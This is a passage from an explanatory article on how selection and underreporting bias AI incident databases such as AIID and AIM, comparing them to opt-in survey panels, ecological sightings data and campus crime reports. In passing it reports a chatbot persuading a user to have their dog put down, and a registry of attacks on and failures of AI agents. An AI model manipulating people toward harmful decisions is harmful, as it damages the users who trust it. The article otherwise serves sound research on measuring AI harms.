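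Suppose a pollster randomly splits a random list of people in half, sending one half a plain invitation and offering the other half a payment. Of those with the plain invitation, 10% respond, and 60% of these respondents use a chatbot. Of those offered money, 30% respond, and 50% of these respondents use one. Because the split was random, the two halves should be alike. If everyone who would respond without payment would also respond with it, then 45% of the additional respondents attracted by the payment must be chatbot users. The more reluctant people therefore use chatbots less, which is direct evidence that selection depends on the answer. The analyst still has to extrapolate to the 70% who did not respond even when offered money. The pollster must also control the invitations, so the method cannot correct data that somebody else has already collected.

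Brady West, Rebecca Andridge and their colleagues take a different approach, which is to show how much the result would move under different degrees of dependence. They first use the measured characteristics to build a proxy, meaning the best available prediction of each person's answer. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the actual answers, and let D be how far the sample's average proxy lies above the population's, in standard deviations. The estimated bias in the raw average, also in standard deviations, is:

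**bias = D × [φ + (1 − φ)r] ÷ [φr + (1 − φ)]**

The analyst cannot estimate φ from the data and has to try several values. At φ = 0, selection depends only on the proxy and is ignorable. At φ = 1, it depends only on the answer itself. If D is 0.5 and r is 0.9, the estimated bias runs from 0.45 to 0.56, so the choice of φ hardly matters. If r is only 0.5, it runs from 0.25 to 1. A range that wide means the conclusion depends on φ. The true bias may also fall outside the range, because the range relies on the model behind the formula.

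A known error in one answer can also help correct another. Since June 2021, one US panel, AP-NORC, has weighted its Covid-19 surveys to match the CDC's vaccination count, which brings their error on that question to zero by construction. The hope is that answers closely tied to vaccination will also improve. Yang and colleagues similarly used vaccination records to adjust the Facebook survey's estimates of vaccine hesitancy, and the median error fell from 13 points to 1. That result probably overstates how well the method works. There was no official count of hesitant people, so the benchmark came from Axios-Ipsos, which had also supplied the relationship between vaccination and hesitancy used in the correction.

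Bradley and colleagues suggest applying the data defect correlation measured for vaccination to other questions, under several scenarios. Reinhart and Tibshirani object that a correlation calculated from the total error reflects untruthful or mistaken answers as well as self-selection. If some people falsely said they were vaccinated, part of the error came from their answers rather than from who responded, and there is no reason to expect this to add the same amount of error to other questions.

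## How does an incident get recorded, and how does that differ from joining an opt-in panel?

People mostly decide for themselves whether to join an opt-in panel. They see an advertisement, sign up and choose which surveys to answer. An AI incident, by contrast, gets recorded only if a series of people notice it, write it down and pass it on, and many of those people have never heard of an incident database.

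Mengesha and colleagues divide this route into six filters, all of which an event has to pass: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. To show how they work, we can contrast a robotaxi killing a pedestrian with a lender's model giving people from certain postcodes lower credit scores than they deserve.

### Six filters between an event and a record

Detection means that somebody can tell harm has occurred. Witnesses and police know about the crash within minutes. Each loan applicant sees only a refusal that looks like any other, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many applicants. Harms that build up over months or years are also hard to detect. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* gives the example of people losing the ability to think critically, which has no single moment that anyone could report.

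The attribution filter requires someone to recognise the harm as an AI failure. That is easy when a car has no driver, but a loan applicant may not know that the lender used a model. Even insiders sometimes have no clear answer about whether AI was to blame. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that blaming an AI system means claiming the harm would not have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Attribution also matters for AIM, since an article about unfair loan refusals that never mentions AI would probably not get the tags AIM's software looks for.

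An incident passes the recording filter if any trace of the harm survives, even if no database lists it. After a car crash, police write a report and the car stores sensor data. A lender may keep a loan application but not the version of the model that scored it. Paeth and colleagues warn that companies may log too little, and that the logs they do keep may be destroyed or corrupted.

An incident is disclosed only if its trace reaches someone who will report it, and many people have reasons to prevent this. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, companies have little incentive to publish problems they find in development and testing, and people who use AI at work or university without permission may hide that they do. Mengesha and colleagues add that attackers don't announce themselves and that governments may suppress terrorism-related incidents. AIID's editors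 have tried to get companies to volunteer information, and since 2023 they have tagged official responses to incidents. But *From Incidents to Insights* found that only 5 of 163 tagged reports were proactive statements from a developer or deployer, and none seemed to have come to AIID directly from a company.

Disclosure also depends on how well victims can publicise what happened. In October 2023, a New Jersey high school learned that AI-generated nude images of its students had reportedly circulated over the summer. Parents wrote to one another, organised meetings and demanded a better response from the school. One student set up a charity and lobbied in Washington with her mother. British outlets began covering the story after the local council acknowledged it. A similar case at a school where the families kept quiet might never have become public.

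Capture means the database picks up the report. *From Incidents to Insights* says that people submit "a very small fraction" of press-covered incidents to AIID, but it does not measure that fraction.

The last filter, scope, is partly a matter of definition. An analyst who adopts AIID's definition of an incident need not count events outside it as missing, but does need to know how often editors reject events that fit. Editors are more likely to wrongly reject unfair credit scoring than a crash, because AIID requires a specific event and a slow pattern can look like an "issue" rather than an incident.

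Nobody has measured how many incidents pass each filter, so the rates below are guesses for illustration. Each rate applies only to incidents that passed the filters above it, so multiplying the rates in a column gives the probability that an incident is recorded.

| Filter | What has to happen | Fatal robotaxi crash | Unfair credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | 99% | 30% |
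| Attribution | Someone connects it to AI | 95% | 30% |
| Recording | A trace of it survives | 99% | 50% |
| Disclosure | The trace reaches someone who reports it | 95% | 10% |
| Capture | A submitter or software finds the report | 90% | 30% |
| Scope | The editors accept it | 99% | 70% |
| **All six** | | **79%** | **0.09%** |

For most of these filters, the crash is no more than about three times as likely to pass as the credit score, and for every filter it is less than ten times as likely. But these ratios multiply, so the crash is more than 800 times as likely to enter the database. Much smaller differences also compound. If one kind of incident had a 90% chance of passing each filter and another had an 80% chance, their chances of being recorded would be 53% and 26%.

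Errors in the guesses also multiply. On these figures, one recorded unfair credit score would represent about 1,060 that happened. If the true detection and disclosure rates were each half as high, it would represent about 4,230.

The credit scores may not have a stable recording probability in any case. Most would stay hidden until a journalist or researcher tested the model, and that one investigation could lead to the whole pattern being detected, attributed, recorded and disclosed at once. Even then, AIID would probably gain one record for the model, rather than thousands for the people it scored. Paeth and colleagues describe this problem in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families, and authorities took children into foster care. AIID lists the whole scandal as one incident, although each family's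 treatment could count as a separate one.

### Who does the selecting

All three databases rely mainly on news, so journalists make the first major selection of which incidents get recorded. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children from AIM, AIAAIC and AIID. The direct harm was sexualisation in 316 of them, for example through fake nude images, and addiction or compulsive use in 79. The researchers warn against concluding that sexualisation is the more common harm. Reporting favours events that are sudden, that courts can deal with and that journalists can easily explain. A child's dependence on a chatbot develops in private and rarely produces a distinct event to report.

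The same collection suggests that a harm's chance of being recorded varies a lot between databases. Jiao and colleagues took 1,143 of their incidents from AIM and 47 from AIID, a ratio of 24 to 1, although AIM's full list is only about six times as long as AIID's. Part of the gap may come from removing duplicates, if the researchers kept the AIM version of an event that appeared in both.

Press interest can also distort comparisons between industries. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched AIM for US incidents affecting workers between January 2023 and August 2024 and found 600 incidents with 6,744 news articles. The incidents tended to concentrate in arts, entertainment and recreation. Ledford notes that the Hollywood strikes received heavy coverage regardless of how exposed that industry's workers were to harm from AI. Ledford had no separate count of harms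 in each industry, and so could not estimate how much press coverage distorted the comparison.

At AIID, the next stage of selection depends largely on a small number of submitters. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932, or 84%. The rest came from an unknown number of anonymous people. Named contributors averaged 40 submissions each, but few were close to that average. In data from March 2025, *From Incidents to Insights* found that most submitters had sent one report, while a handful had sent hundreds.

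The most prolific submitters to the AI Incident Database (AIID) were its current or former editors, and AIID describes one of its board members as a leading contributor of reports. Some of the people who find sources therefore also decide what to do with them. Submitters still draw on a wide range of publications. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 websites, but only 96 named submitters, plus some anonymous ones.

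Mengesha and colleagues summarise correspondence between AIID and its contributors, which indicates that most contributors read an article about an incident and then submit it, rather than searching systematically. Some also set up keyword alerts, run searches, or use language models and Google Translate to cover foreign-language news. For many incidents, the chance of being recorded therefore depends on what a few dozen people happen to read.

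There is less evidence on when people stop looking. *From Incidents to Insights* reports an informal conversation with one prolific submitter, who said they stopped searching for more articles about an incident when new ones no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time. Because this is one person's account and concerns further articles about a known incident, it does not show how long anybody looks for new incidents. It does mean that the number of reports attached to an incident, which ranged from 1 to 58, is a poor measure of press attention.

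Submitters' interests can affect which incidents get recorded. *From Incidents to Insights* found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. It cautions that the focus on police technology may be a sampling effect, since a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. If those editors had been more interested in hospital software, AIID might contain more hospital incidents even though no more had occurred.

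The database's early sponsors also influenced which companies appeared in it. McGregor (2021) wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that employees of Partnership on AI member organisations had reported much of the original data. He called this a major reason why Google, Facebook, Amazon, OpenAI, YouTube and Microsoft were among the companies with the most reports. Even so, more than half of the incidents involved systems from much smaller organisations. The size of the distortion is hard to estimate, because companies whose products reach billions of people would probably have had many incidents anyway.

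McGregor also acknowledged that most submitters lived in the English-speaking world and that the database was then English-only. Four years later, *From Incidents to Insights* found that submissions still came almost exclusively from English-language media. An incident in Jakarta may therefore have little chance of reaching AIID unless an English-language outlet reports it, even if Indonesian newspapers covered it thoroughly.

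AIM has no submitters, so its selection of incidents does not depend on what particular volunteers like to read. It still depends on what newsrooms cover, and Mengesha and colleagues think AIM and AIID probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. An incident that no newspaper covers will usually be missing from both.

### How an opt-in panel compares

| | Opt-in panel | Incident database |
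|---|---|---|
| What enters | People | Events, with boundaries that editors or software draw |
| Who decides | Mainly the respondent | Victims, companies, journalists, submitters and editors |
| What makes entry likelier | Free time, payment, interest in the topic | Severity, novelty, a well-known company, a vocal victim |
| Why some stay out | Lack of time or interest | Also legal risk, embarrassment and secrecy |
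| Links between entries | Friends may recruit one another | One story can prompt or crowd out others |
| Who or what has almost no chance | People without internet access | Harms nobody notices or connects to AI |
| Bad entries | Multiple accounts, automated or careless answers | Duplicates, merged events, false allegations |

A panel member has an age, an address and an education before the survey starts, and a census records the same traits. Incidents are less uniform. One AIID entry covers a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal crashes, while other entries cover single crashes. Paeth and colleagues explain that sources often group crashes together without giving editors a way to separate them. A weight of ten on such an entry could mean ten investigations or ten times as many crashes.

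Third parties also make most of the decisions that determine whether an incident gets recorded. A pollster can try to predict who will answer a survey from people's own characteristics, but a victim's characteristics may explain much less about whether an incident is recorded. Jiao and colleagues point out that a harmed child is often not the person who accepted an app's terms or who could seek a remedy. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, for example, students used an app to make fake nude images of girls who had never used it. Whether such a case gets recorded depends on parents, schools, police and reporters, who each respond to different pressures.

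Journalists look for severe and surprising events, so the severity of the harm is often the reason an AI incident gets covered. Anyone using these reports to estimate how severe AI incidents typically are would have a sample that journalists chose largely for severity. In an opt-in panel, a link between taking part and the answer is usually a side effect, as when people who volunteer for surveys turn out to do more volunteering in general.

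News reports often don't establish how bad the damage was, which makes it hard for an analyst to hold severity fixed by comparing only incidents that did similar damage. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, researchers coded 499 incidents and imagined the "worst-case scenario" whenever they could not tell whether harm had occurred. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the researchers assumed that this was the wrong decision. Jiao and colleagues also marked plausible worst cases. When two people did this independently, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

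Novelty is even harder to hold fixed, because it depends on what journalists have already covered. A first robotaxi death would be international news, but a fiftieth might get only a paragraph in a local paper. Two identical crashes can therefore have very different chances of being recorded.

An analyst can't assume that the worst incidents are always the best covered, because companies may conceal some of them. People who ignore a survey invitation are mostly busy or uninterested, but a company that knows its model has harmed customers may have a strong reason to keep quiet, and that reason gets stronger as the likely damages grow. Severity makes recording more likely for a death in the street, which is nearly impossible to hide, but it could make recording less likely for a leak of patient records that only the hospital's supplier has noticed, which might be easier to hide.

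The usual survey methods also assume that people enter a sample independently of one another, but coverage of one incident often affects whether others are recorded. Coverage of a school deepfake case may lead parents and reporters elsewhere to make similar cases public. *From Incidents to Insights* quotes a journalist's observation that a Tesla's collision with a parked police car was the third reported crash of a Tesla on Autopilot into a parked emergency vehicle. The earlier crashes helped make this one newsworthy. Covering one story can also keep others from being reported, since a newsroom whose only technology reporter is covering a major lawsuit may miss smaller incidents that week.

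This makes annual totals more variable than they look. Suppose a database gains an average of 360 records a year. If the records entered independently, chance alone would typically move the annual total by about 19 (√360). If they entered in groups of six, because each notable story led to five similar ones, it would typically move by about 46 (√(6 × 360)). Someone who assumed independence would think a rise of 50 was very unlikely to be due to chance, when it might well be.

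Some harms have almost no chance of being recorded. A polling firm can recruit people without internet access by post, but there is no comparable way to reach harms that nobody has noticed. Paeth and colleagues discuss harms spread over thousands of people that may be impossible to observe in any one of them. Their example is a claim that YouTube disproportionately showed videos alleging election fraud to users who already doubted the election. A single user could not have discovered this from their own recommendations. AIID includes that case and others like it, but such cases can be recorded only if somebody studies the system as a whole.

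The entries that get in are not always separate, real events. AIID may hold one record for a disinformation campaign and others for individual episodes within it, because Atherton and McGregor allow both where each is useful and well supported. They also state that the database records public allegations and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim", so an accusation that later proves false could remain as an incident until an editor revises it. Mengesha and colleagues matched 12 AIID entries from 2025 to their question about chatbots and self-harm. Only six concerned individual people. Three others described safety tests in which a chatbot had given a harmful reply, and three were general accounts of the problem.

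Opt-in panels have many similar problems. Some people belong to several panels and fill in surveys for small payments most days, so a few people can supply a large share of the answers, much as a few contributors supply most of AIID's sources. People are more likely to finish a survey on a topic they care about, so whether they respond can depend directly on what their answer would be. Some lie about their age or country to qualify for a paid survey, and others use software to answer under many names. Pollsters therefore cannot assume that every response comes from a different, real person, just as analysts cannot assume that every incident record describes a different, real event.

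Incident databases have one advantage over opt-in panels, because outsiders can study the people who select what gets recorded. The AI Incident Database's downloadable data give the submission date of every report and, unless the submitter chose to be anonymous, the submitter's name. Its *Apps and Summaries* page has a leaderboard of submitters, a calendar of their daily submissions, a chart of the delay between incidents and their first reports, and a chart of the publications that supply the most reports. An analyst could use these to check whether a sudden rise in one type of incident came from a single contributor.

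Some of the selection also follows traits that an analyst can measure, at least for recorded incidents. Incidents seem more likely to be recorded if they involve English-speaking countries, large technology companies or industries that reporters like to cover. Analysts could weight incidents by country, developer and sector, much as they weight panel members by age and education. If a crash in Brazil is less likely to enter AIID than the same crash in Texas mainly because the local press writes in Portuguese, giving Brazilian crashes a larger weight would correct much of the error. The correction would fail if the Brazilian crashes that reached the English-language press were unusually deadly, because the larger weight would then amplify a few unrepresentative cases.

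## Can incidents be weighted when no list of all incidents exists?

An analyst who wants to weight Brazilian crashes more heavily than Texan ones has to decide how much more. In the town poll, each group's weight was its census count divided by its number of respondents. The equivalent weight for Brazilian crashes would be the number that happened divided by the number on record, but nobody has counted how many happened.

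Pollsters usually want an average, such as the share of adults who use a chatbot, and they already know roughly how many adults there are. People who consult an incident database often want the number of incidents itself, and they have only the incidents that reached the database. This causes problems for every method that pollsters use.

### What pollsters have that incident analysts lack

Calibration chooses weights that reproduce known totals. Suppose a database holds 90 records and an analyst believes that 4,100 incidents happened. Weights that add up to 4,100 will give an estimate of 4,100 whatever the records contain, so the calculation only returns the number the analyst put in. Calibration could still help estimate details within a total that comes from another source. If police counted every robotaxi crash, an analyst could weight the database's crash records to match that count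 and then estimate how many crashes involved a cyclist.

Inverse-probability weighting needs a model of which incidents get recorded. Chen and colleagues state that a self-selected sample cannot supply such a model by itself. An incident database, for example, contains only recorded incidents, so a model fitted to it alone would fit best by giving each incident a recording probability of 100%. Every weight would then be one, and the estimated number of incidents would equal the number of records.

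To correct for reporting bias, an analyst needs information about the incidents that the database missed. In a poll, this kind of information comes from a reference sample. For AI incidents, that would be a random sample of all incidents, recorded or not, with the country, severity and type of system noted for each. Statisticians normally draw such a sample from a frame, which is a list of everything in the population. Survey firms can buy lists of addresses to use as frames, but no comparable list exists for AI incidents such as unfair loan refusals.

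A reference sample of incidents would also make much of the weighting unnecessary, because an analyst could estimate the total number of incidents from a random sample alone. In the town example, the government survey similarly implied a population of 10,000 without the poll. The database could still add detail about what went wrong and which companies were involved.

### Fifty serious records and forty minor ones

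Suppose an analyst nevertheless estimates a recording probability for each type of incident. The database holds 50 records of serious incidents and 40 of minor ones, and the analyst believes it captures 50% of serious incidents and 1% of minor ones.

| | Records | Recording probability | Weight | Estimated events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 50 | 50% | 2 | 100 |
| Minor | 40 | 1% | 100 | 4,000 |
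| Minor, if recording is rarer | 40 | 0.5% | 200 | 8,000 |

Weighting reduces the share of serious incidents from 56% of the records to only about 2% of the estimated events. The estimated total, however, depends almost entirely on the probability that a minor incident is recorded. If that probability is 0.5% instead of 1%, there were 8,000 minor incidents instead of 4,000, and the total rises from 4,100 to 8,100. The database would contain 40 minor incidents in either case, so it can't be used to tell which probability is right.

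The same half-point error would hardly matter for serious incidents. If the database captured 49.5% of them instead of 50%, its 50 records would represent 101 events instead of 100. Estimates are most sensitive to errors in the smallest probabilities, which are also the hardest to measure. An analyst who traced 1,000 minor incidents through some other source would expect to find ten of them in the database if the probability were 1%, and five if it were 0.5%. Chance would often move either figure by two or three, so even a sample of 1,000 might not show which probability is right.

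Rare recording also makes the estimate unstable, even when the analyst knows the recording probabilities exactly. Each minor record stands for 100 events, so one more submission adds 100 to the estimated total. If incidents enter the database independently, chance would typically move the estimate of serious incidents by about 10 and the estimate of minor incidents by about 630.

Hefley, Tyre and colleagues (2013) discuss this problem in *Nondetection sampling bias in marked presence-only data*, which presents a method they developed for chance sightings of whooping cranes. They weight each sighting by the inverse of its probability of detection, and warn that this may lose too much precision when those probabilities are imprecise or vary a lot. One remedy they mention is trimming, which means capping the largest weights. Trimming is less of a problem for pollsters, who can rescale the trimmed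 weights to add up to the known population. In a count of incidents, trimming directly lowers the estimate. Capping the weights at 20 in the example would give a steadier estimate of 800 minor incidents, which is far too low if 4,000 happened.

### Incidents that never get recorded

If a type of incident has zero probability of being recorded, its weight is undefined (one divided by zero), and there are no records to apply it to. Suppose 3,000 people in the example also suffered a harm that nobody can notice or connect to AI. The weighted total would still be 4,100, but the true total would be 7,100.

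*On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018) argues that inference from a non-probability sample fails even if the analyst knows the exact inclusion probability of every unit in the sample. Each of those units must have had some chance of inclusion, so their probabilities provide no information about units that had none.

This gap distorts a count of incidents more than it distorts a typical poll. The town's census had counted the adults without an internet connection, so the weights still added up to the right number of people. No census counts the incidents that nobody can record, so they are missing from the total as well as from the average.

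An analyst also can't tell a type of incident that never gets recorded from one that never happens. Even a type that is sometimes recorded can be missing by chance. If each case of a harm has an independent 1% chance of being recorded and 100 cases occur, there is a 37% chance that the database contains none of them. Abraham and colleagues sort AI harms into phases, much as epidemiologists sort outbreaks. They call the earliest phase "no evidenced occurrence" and say that it reflects limits in detection and reporting and does not guarantee that no harm has happened.

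### Why more sightings do not reveal how many trees there are

Ecologists have studied a very similar problem in what they call presence-only data. Museum specimens and amateur sightings record where somebody found a species, but not where people looked and failed to find it. An incident database likewise lists only the harms that somebody noticed.

Fithian, Elith and colleagues (2014), in *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models*, set out the mathematics using records of eucalypt trees in south-eastern Australia. The expected density of records at a place is the density of trees multiplied by the chance that somebody records a given tree. Let x be the features that affect how many trees grow there, such as climate, and z the features that affect observers, such as distance from a road. The model is:

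**log(density of records) = (α + βx) + (γ + δz)**

The number α sets how common the trees are overall, and γ sets how likely people are to record them overall. If there were twice as many trees and people were half as likely to record each one, α would rise by log 2 and γ would fall by log 2. Their sum would not change, so the pattern of records would be the same. Collecting more records doesn't help separate α from γ, because the data determine only α + γ.

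Fithian and colleagues point out that the estimate from one popular model for these data, which seems to measure total abundance, always equals the number of records. The same thing happened above when the model of recording gave every incident a probability of 100%.

Sightings can still show where a species is relatively common if the features that affect the trees differ from those that affect the observers, but often they don't. Fithian and colleagues estimate that a tree near Sydney was about 10,000 times as likely to be recorded as one in the most rugged inland areas. Most people in the region live near the coast, and the difference between day and night temperatures also depends on distance from the coast. If a species is recorded less often inland, it might prefer a coastal climate, or there might be fewer people to see it.

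The same ambiguity affects incidents. A country where people use AI heavily probably has more incidents, and it probably also has more technology reporters. If the United States has many records, an analyst can't tell from them how much each factor contributed. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), which applies its model to tuberculosis, confirms that this type of model can't separate a characteristic's effect on the number of cases from its effect on the chance of reporting them without either some completely reported observations or outside knowledge about the likely parameter values.

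Fithian and colleagues combined the sightings with outside data from planned surveys at more than 32,000 sites. To do this, they assumed that observers' habits distort the records of all 36 species in the same proportions. If people over-record one species near Sydney by a factor of five because they spend more time there, they probably over-record the others there by about as much. Survey data on common trees can then correct the sightings of rare ones, and in tests this substantially improved predictions for species with little survey data. But for a species with sightings alone, the method gives only its range, not the number of trees.

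An analyst of AI incidents could similarly assume that the press over-covers the United States relative to Brazil by the same factor for every kind of harm. That assumption seems doubtful, because a fatal crash is probably more likely to be reported in other languages than a wrongly refused benefit. The analyst would also need good data on at least some kinds of harm to estimate the factor.

### Counting companies instead of incidents

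Without a list of all incidents, the most promising approach is to use companies, deployments or users as the unit of analysis, because partial lists of these exist. An analyst could try to estimate the average number of incidents per company and multiply it by the number of companies. The population size would then be known, and company accounts would supply characteristics for weighting, such as size and industry.

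Ecologists have successfully weighted areas of land. In *Descriptive inference using large, unrepresentative nonprobability samples*, Boyd, Stewart and Pescott (2024) estimated what share of Britain's one-kilometre grid squares contain heather, and how that share changed between 1987–1999 and 2010–2019. Volunteers had recorded plants in only some squares, but the full list of squares is known, along with each square's elevation and proportion of protected land. The researchers applied six survey methods, including poststratification, a doubly robust estimator and multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), and compared the results with a map based largely on satellite images. Most of the methods brought both the shares and the trend closer to the map's figures, although the usual uncertainty intervals generally missed those figures.

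This worked partly because the data could show where heather was absent. Boyd and colleagues treated a square as sampled if volunteers had recorded any vascular plant there, and assumed that the volunteers would also have recorded heather if it was present. A square with records of buttercups but not heather therefore counted as having no heather. Incident databases have no equivalent, because a journalist who investigates a company's AI system and finds nothing wrong has nothing to submit. An analyst could treat any company with at least one record as "visited" and assume it had no other kinds of incident, but a reporter covering a company's chatbot will not normally have checked its hiring software.

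Without real absences, an analyst has no good way to handle the companies that do not appear in the database. Suppose that 1,000 small companies use AI. Half of them have five incidents a year and the other half have none, and the database captures 5% of incidents. About 125 of the year's 2,500 incidents reach the database, spread over about 113 companies. The roughly 887 missing companies include about 387 that had five incidents each and 500 that had none. If the analyst assumes that the missing companies had no incidents, the estimate is 125. If the analyst assumes that they resemble the companies on record, which average 1.1 recorded incidents each, the estimate is about 1,100. Both estimates are much too low, because the database also misses most of the incidents at the companies it does include.

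### What a list of SEC registrants can and cannot provide

The best existing list may be the one kept by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires companies that sell shares to the public to file regular reports. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these filings to check whether companies had warned investors about a type of AI risk before it caused harm. They merged records from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into 9,001 incidents and identified the companies that provided or deployed each system. They then collected filings from 328 registered companies involved in at least one incident.

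This design was sensible for the study's question, but it would not work for estimating how often companies have incidents. The 328 companies were included because they had recorded incidents, so a company with none could not have been chosen. Weighting those 328 to represent all registrants would be like estimating how often drivers crash from a sample of people who had made insurance claims.

An analyst could instead start with the SEC's complete list of companies and look up each one in the databases. This would give a proper denominator, but most companies would have no recorded incidents, and the analyst would not know why. A regional lender with no records might have a fair scoring model, or an unfair one that no reporter has examined. Company size doesn't help separate these explanations, because large companies both use more AI and attract more press coverage. Five of them (Alphabet,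 Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to filings from before and after the event.

The filings are also a poor check on the zeros, because a filing that doesn't mention an incident is weak evidence that none happened. Companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, but a single harmful incident may be too small to matter to investors in a very large company. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents. In half of the cases, the company's filings did not mention the relevant type of risk either before the incident or in the next report.

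The SEC's list also leaves out many of the organisations linked to the most incidents. Only 2,230 of the 9,001 incidents involved a registrant. OpenAI, which is not a registrant, was linked to more incidents than any registrant except Alphabet, and TikTok, Anthropic and X also had many. Even a perfect estimate for registrants would not cover the organisations behind the other 6,771 incidents.

Even a complete list with compulsory reporting would not solve the problem. US colleges that receive federal student aid must publish the number of sexual assaults reported on their campuses each year. Bradshaw and Blei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, analysed these figures for 1,973 institutions between 2014 and 2019. The number was zero in 42% of the annual records, and 22% of institutions had no reported assaults in any year. Some of these zeros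 came from colleges with up to 36,000 students, where it is hard to believe that no assault took place. Every college was on the list and had filed a return, but students may not have told their college about assaults.

The number of reported assaults rose by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018, while the number of students barely changed. That could mean more assaults or a greater willingness to report them. Bradshaw and Blei used estimates from a national crime survey, which also asks about crimes not reported to the police, to help separate the two. Their results suggest that reporting became more common, but the survey estimates are themselves uncertain. For people aged 18 to 20, the estimated rate rose from 1.2 assaults per 1,000 people in 2014 to 10.1 in 2018, and the 2014 figure came with a warning about its reliability.

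Lists of deployments and users have gaps too. Nobody registers copies of an open-source deepfake tool, for example. Abraham and colleagues estimated how many were in use by counting the stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight popular projects, and halving the value of each star every 24 months. Stars measure interest among programmers and may have little to do with how many people make harmful videos. A list of users would also leave out victims who never used the system, such as a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi.

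Changing the unit from incidents to companies or vehicles solves part of the problem, because a list of them gives the analyst a known population and possibly a measure of exposure. But estimating how many incidents each company or vehicle had still depends on the recording probability.

### Correcting the mix is easier than estimating the number

An analyst who only wants to know what share of incidents are serious needs less information than one who wants to estimate the total number. The weighted mean that Chen and colleagues recommend has the weights in both the numerator and the denominator, so if the analyst overestimates every recording probability by the same factor, the error cancels. The same error would bias an estimate of the total, which is the sum of the weights.

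| Recording probability, serious | Recording probability, minor | Serious events | Minor events | Total | Share serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 100 | 4,000 | 4,100 | 2.4% |
| 25% | 0.5% | 200 | 8,000 | 8,200 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 8,000 | 8,100 | 1.2% |

Halving both recording probabilities doubles the estimated total but leaves the estimated share of serious incidents unchanged. We can therefore correct the share knowing only that a serious incident is 50 times as likely to be recorded as a minor one. If that ratio is really 100, as in the last row, the corrected share is wrong by a factor of two.

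These ratios can be hard to establish. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures about AI agents, which are systems that take actions using software tools. Somebody suffered actual harm in 184 of them (38%). The share was 89% among real-world attacks and failures without an attacker, but 2% among vulnerabilities and demonstrations that researchers published. If researchers had published twice as many of these, with the same 2% causing harm, the overall share would have been 24%, although agents would have been no safer. To correct for this, an analyst would need to know how much more likely a researcher's discovery is to become public than a failure inside a company. Kumar and colleagues do not attempt the correction, and say that the registry cannot support estimates of failure rates.

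Official statisticians can have the same difficulty with totals. *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (2026) reports that Uruguay's 2023 census missed many people, especially in vulnerable groups, so the completed forms alone could not provide totals for most of what the census was meant to measure. Comparing the raw count with the 2011 census would also have given a misleading figure for population change, because the earlier census had missed far fewer people. It is much harder to know where to look for missing AI incidents than for people missed by a census, who at least live somewhere in the country.

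### Attempts to adjust AI incident data

No published study appears to have applied survey weights to AI incident records, though several have tried to deal with reporting biases in other ways.

Abraham and colleagues come closest to doing this. Their driverless-car incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported, so they estimate reporting delays and raise the counts for recent months to allow for incidents not yet reported. They then divide the counts by a measure of exposure. For deepfakes, they also include worldwide Google searches for the term in their model, to remove increases caused by public attention. This adjustment has the same weakness that ecologists found with climate and distance from the coast. People may search for "deepfake" more because harmful deepfakes have increased, and the adjustment would then remove part of the real increase. The researchers concluded that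 this kind of modelling was inadequate for determining risk by itself, and proposed that expert panels use it alongside other evidence.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, builds an index of incidents from AIID's counts and figures from AI companies and other sources. The paper identifies two biases in AIID that work in opposite directions. Growing public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, while individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper says underreporting probably "heavily dominates", but does not derive weights from that judgement.

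Another approach is to calculate how wrong a result could be. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes using bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski, which work like the widest range for the town poll. In the example of 50 serious and 40 minor records, if half of all incidents went unreported, there were 180 incidents in total. The serious share could then be anywhere from 28% (if all the missing incidents were minor) to 78% (if they were all serious). If 90% went unreported, the range is 6% to 96%. The analyst still has to supply the fraction of incidents that went unreported.

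Mengesha and colleagues rate the probability that an incident is recorded only as high, moderate or low, and look outside the databases to estimate the true number of harms. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they give no estimate. When they applied their approach to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify either trend.

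## Does the bias cancel if only the trend matters?

Many people who consult an incident database don't need to know how many AI incidents there are if they know whether the number is rising. A bathroom scale that always reads 10% too high still correctly shows a 5% weight gain. Similarly, if a database always misses the same proportion of incidents, its records should grow at the same percentage rate as the incidents themselves.

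Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparing AI incidents across two periods is more robust than estimating the harm in either one, because "stable sources of bias and uncertainty cancel out", provided that the measurement protocol stays fixed. For example, they estimate that chatbots had 2.4 million harmful conversations related to self-harm in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, using OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users have relevant conversations. If the true share were 0.3% in both years, the totals would double to 4.8 million and 8 million, but harm would still have grown by a factor of about 1.7. If the true share had instead fallen from 0.3% in 2024 to 0.15% in 2025, harm would have fallen by 17%, from 4.8 million conversations to 4 million.

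### What has to stay constant

Leave duplicates and false entries aside for the moment. Let N be the number of events in a year, R the number of records, and p̄ the average recording probability across all events. Then R = N × p̄, give or take chance. Dividing year 2 by year 1 gives:

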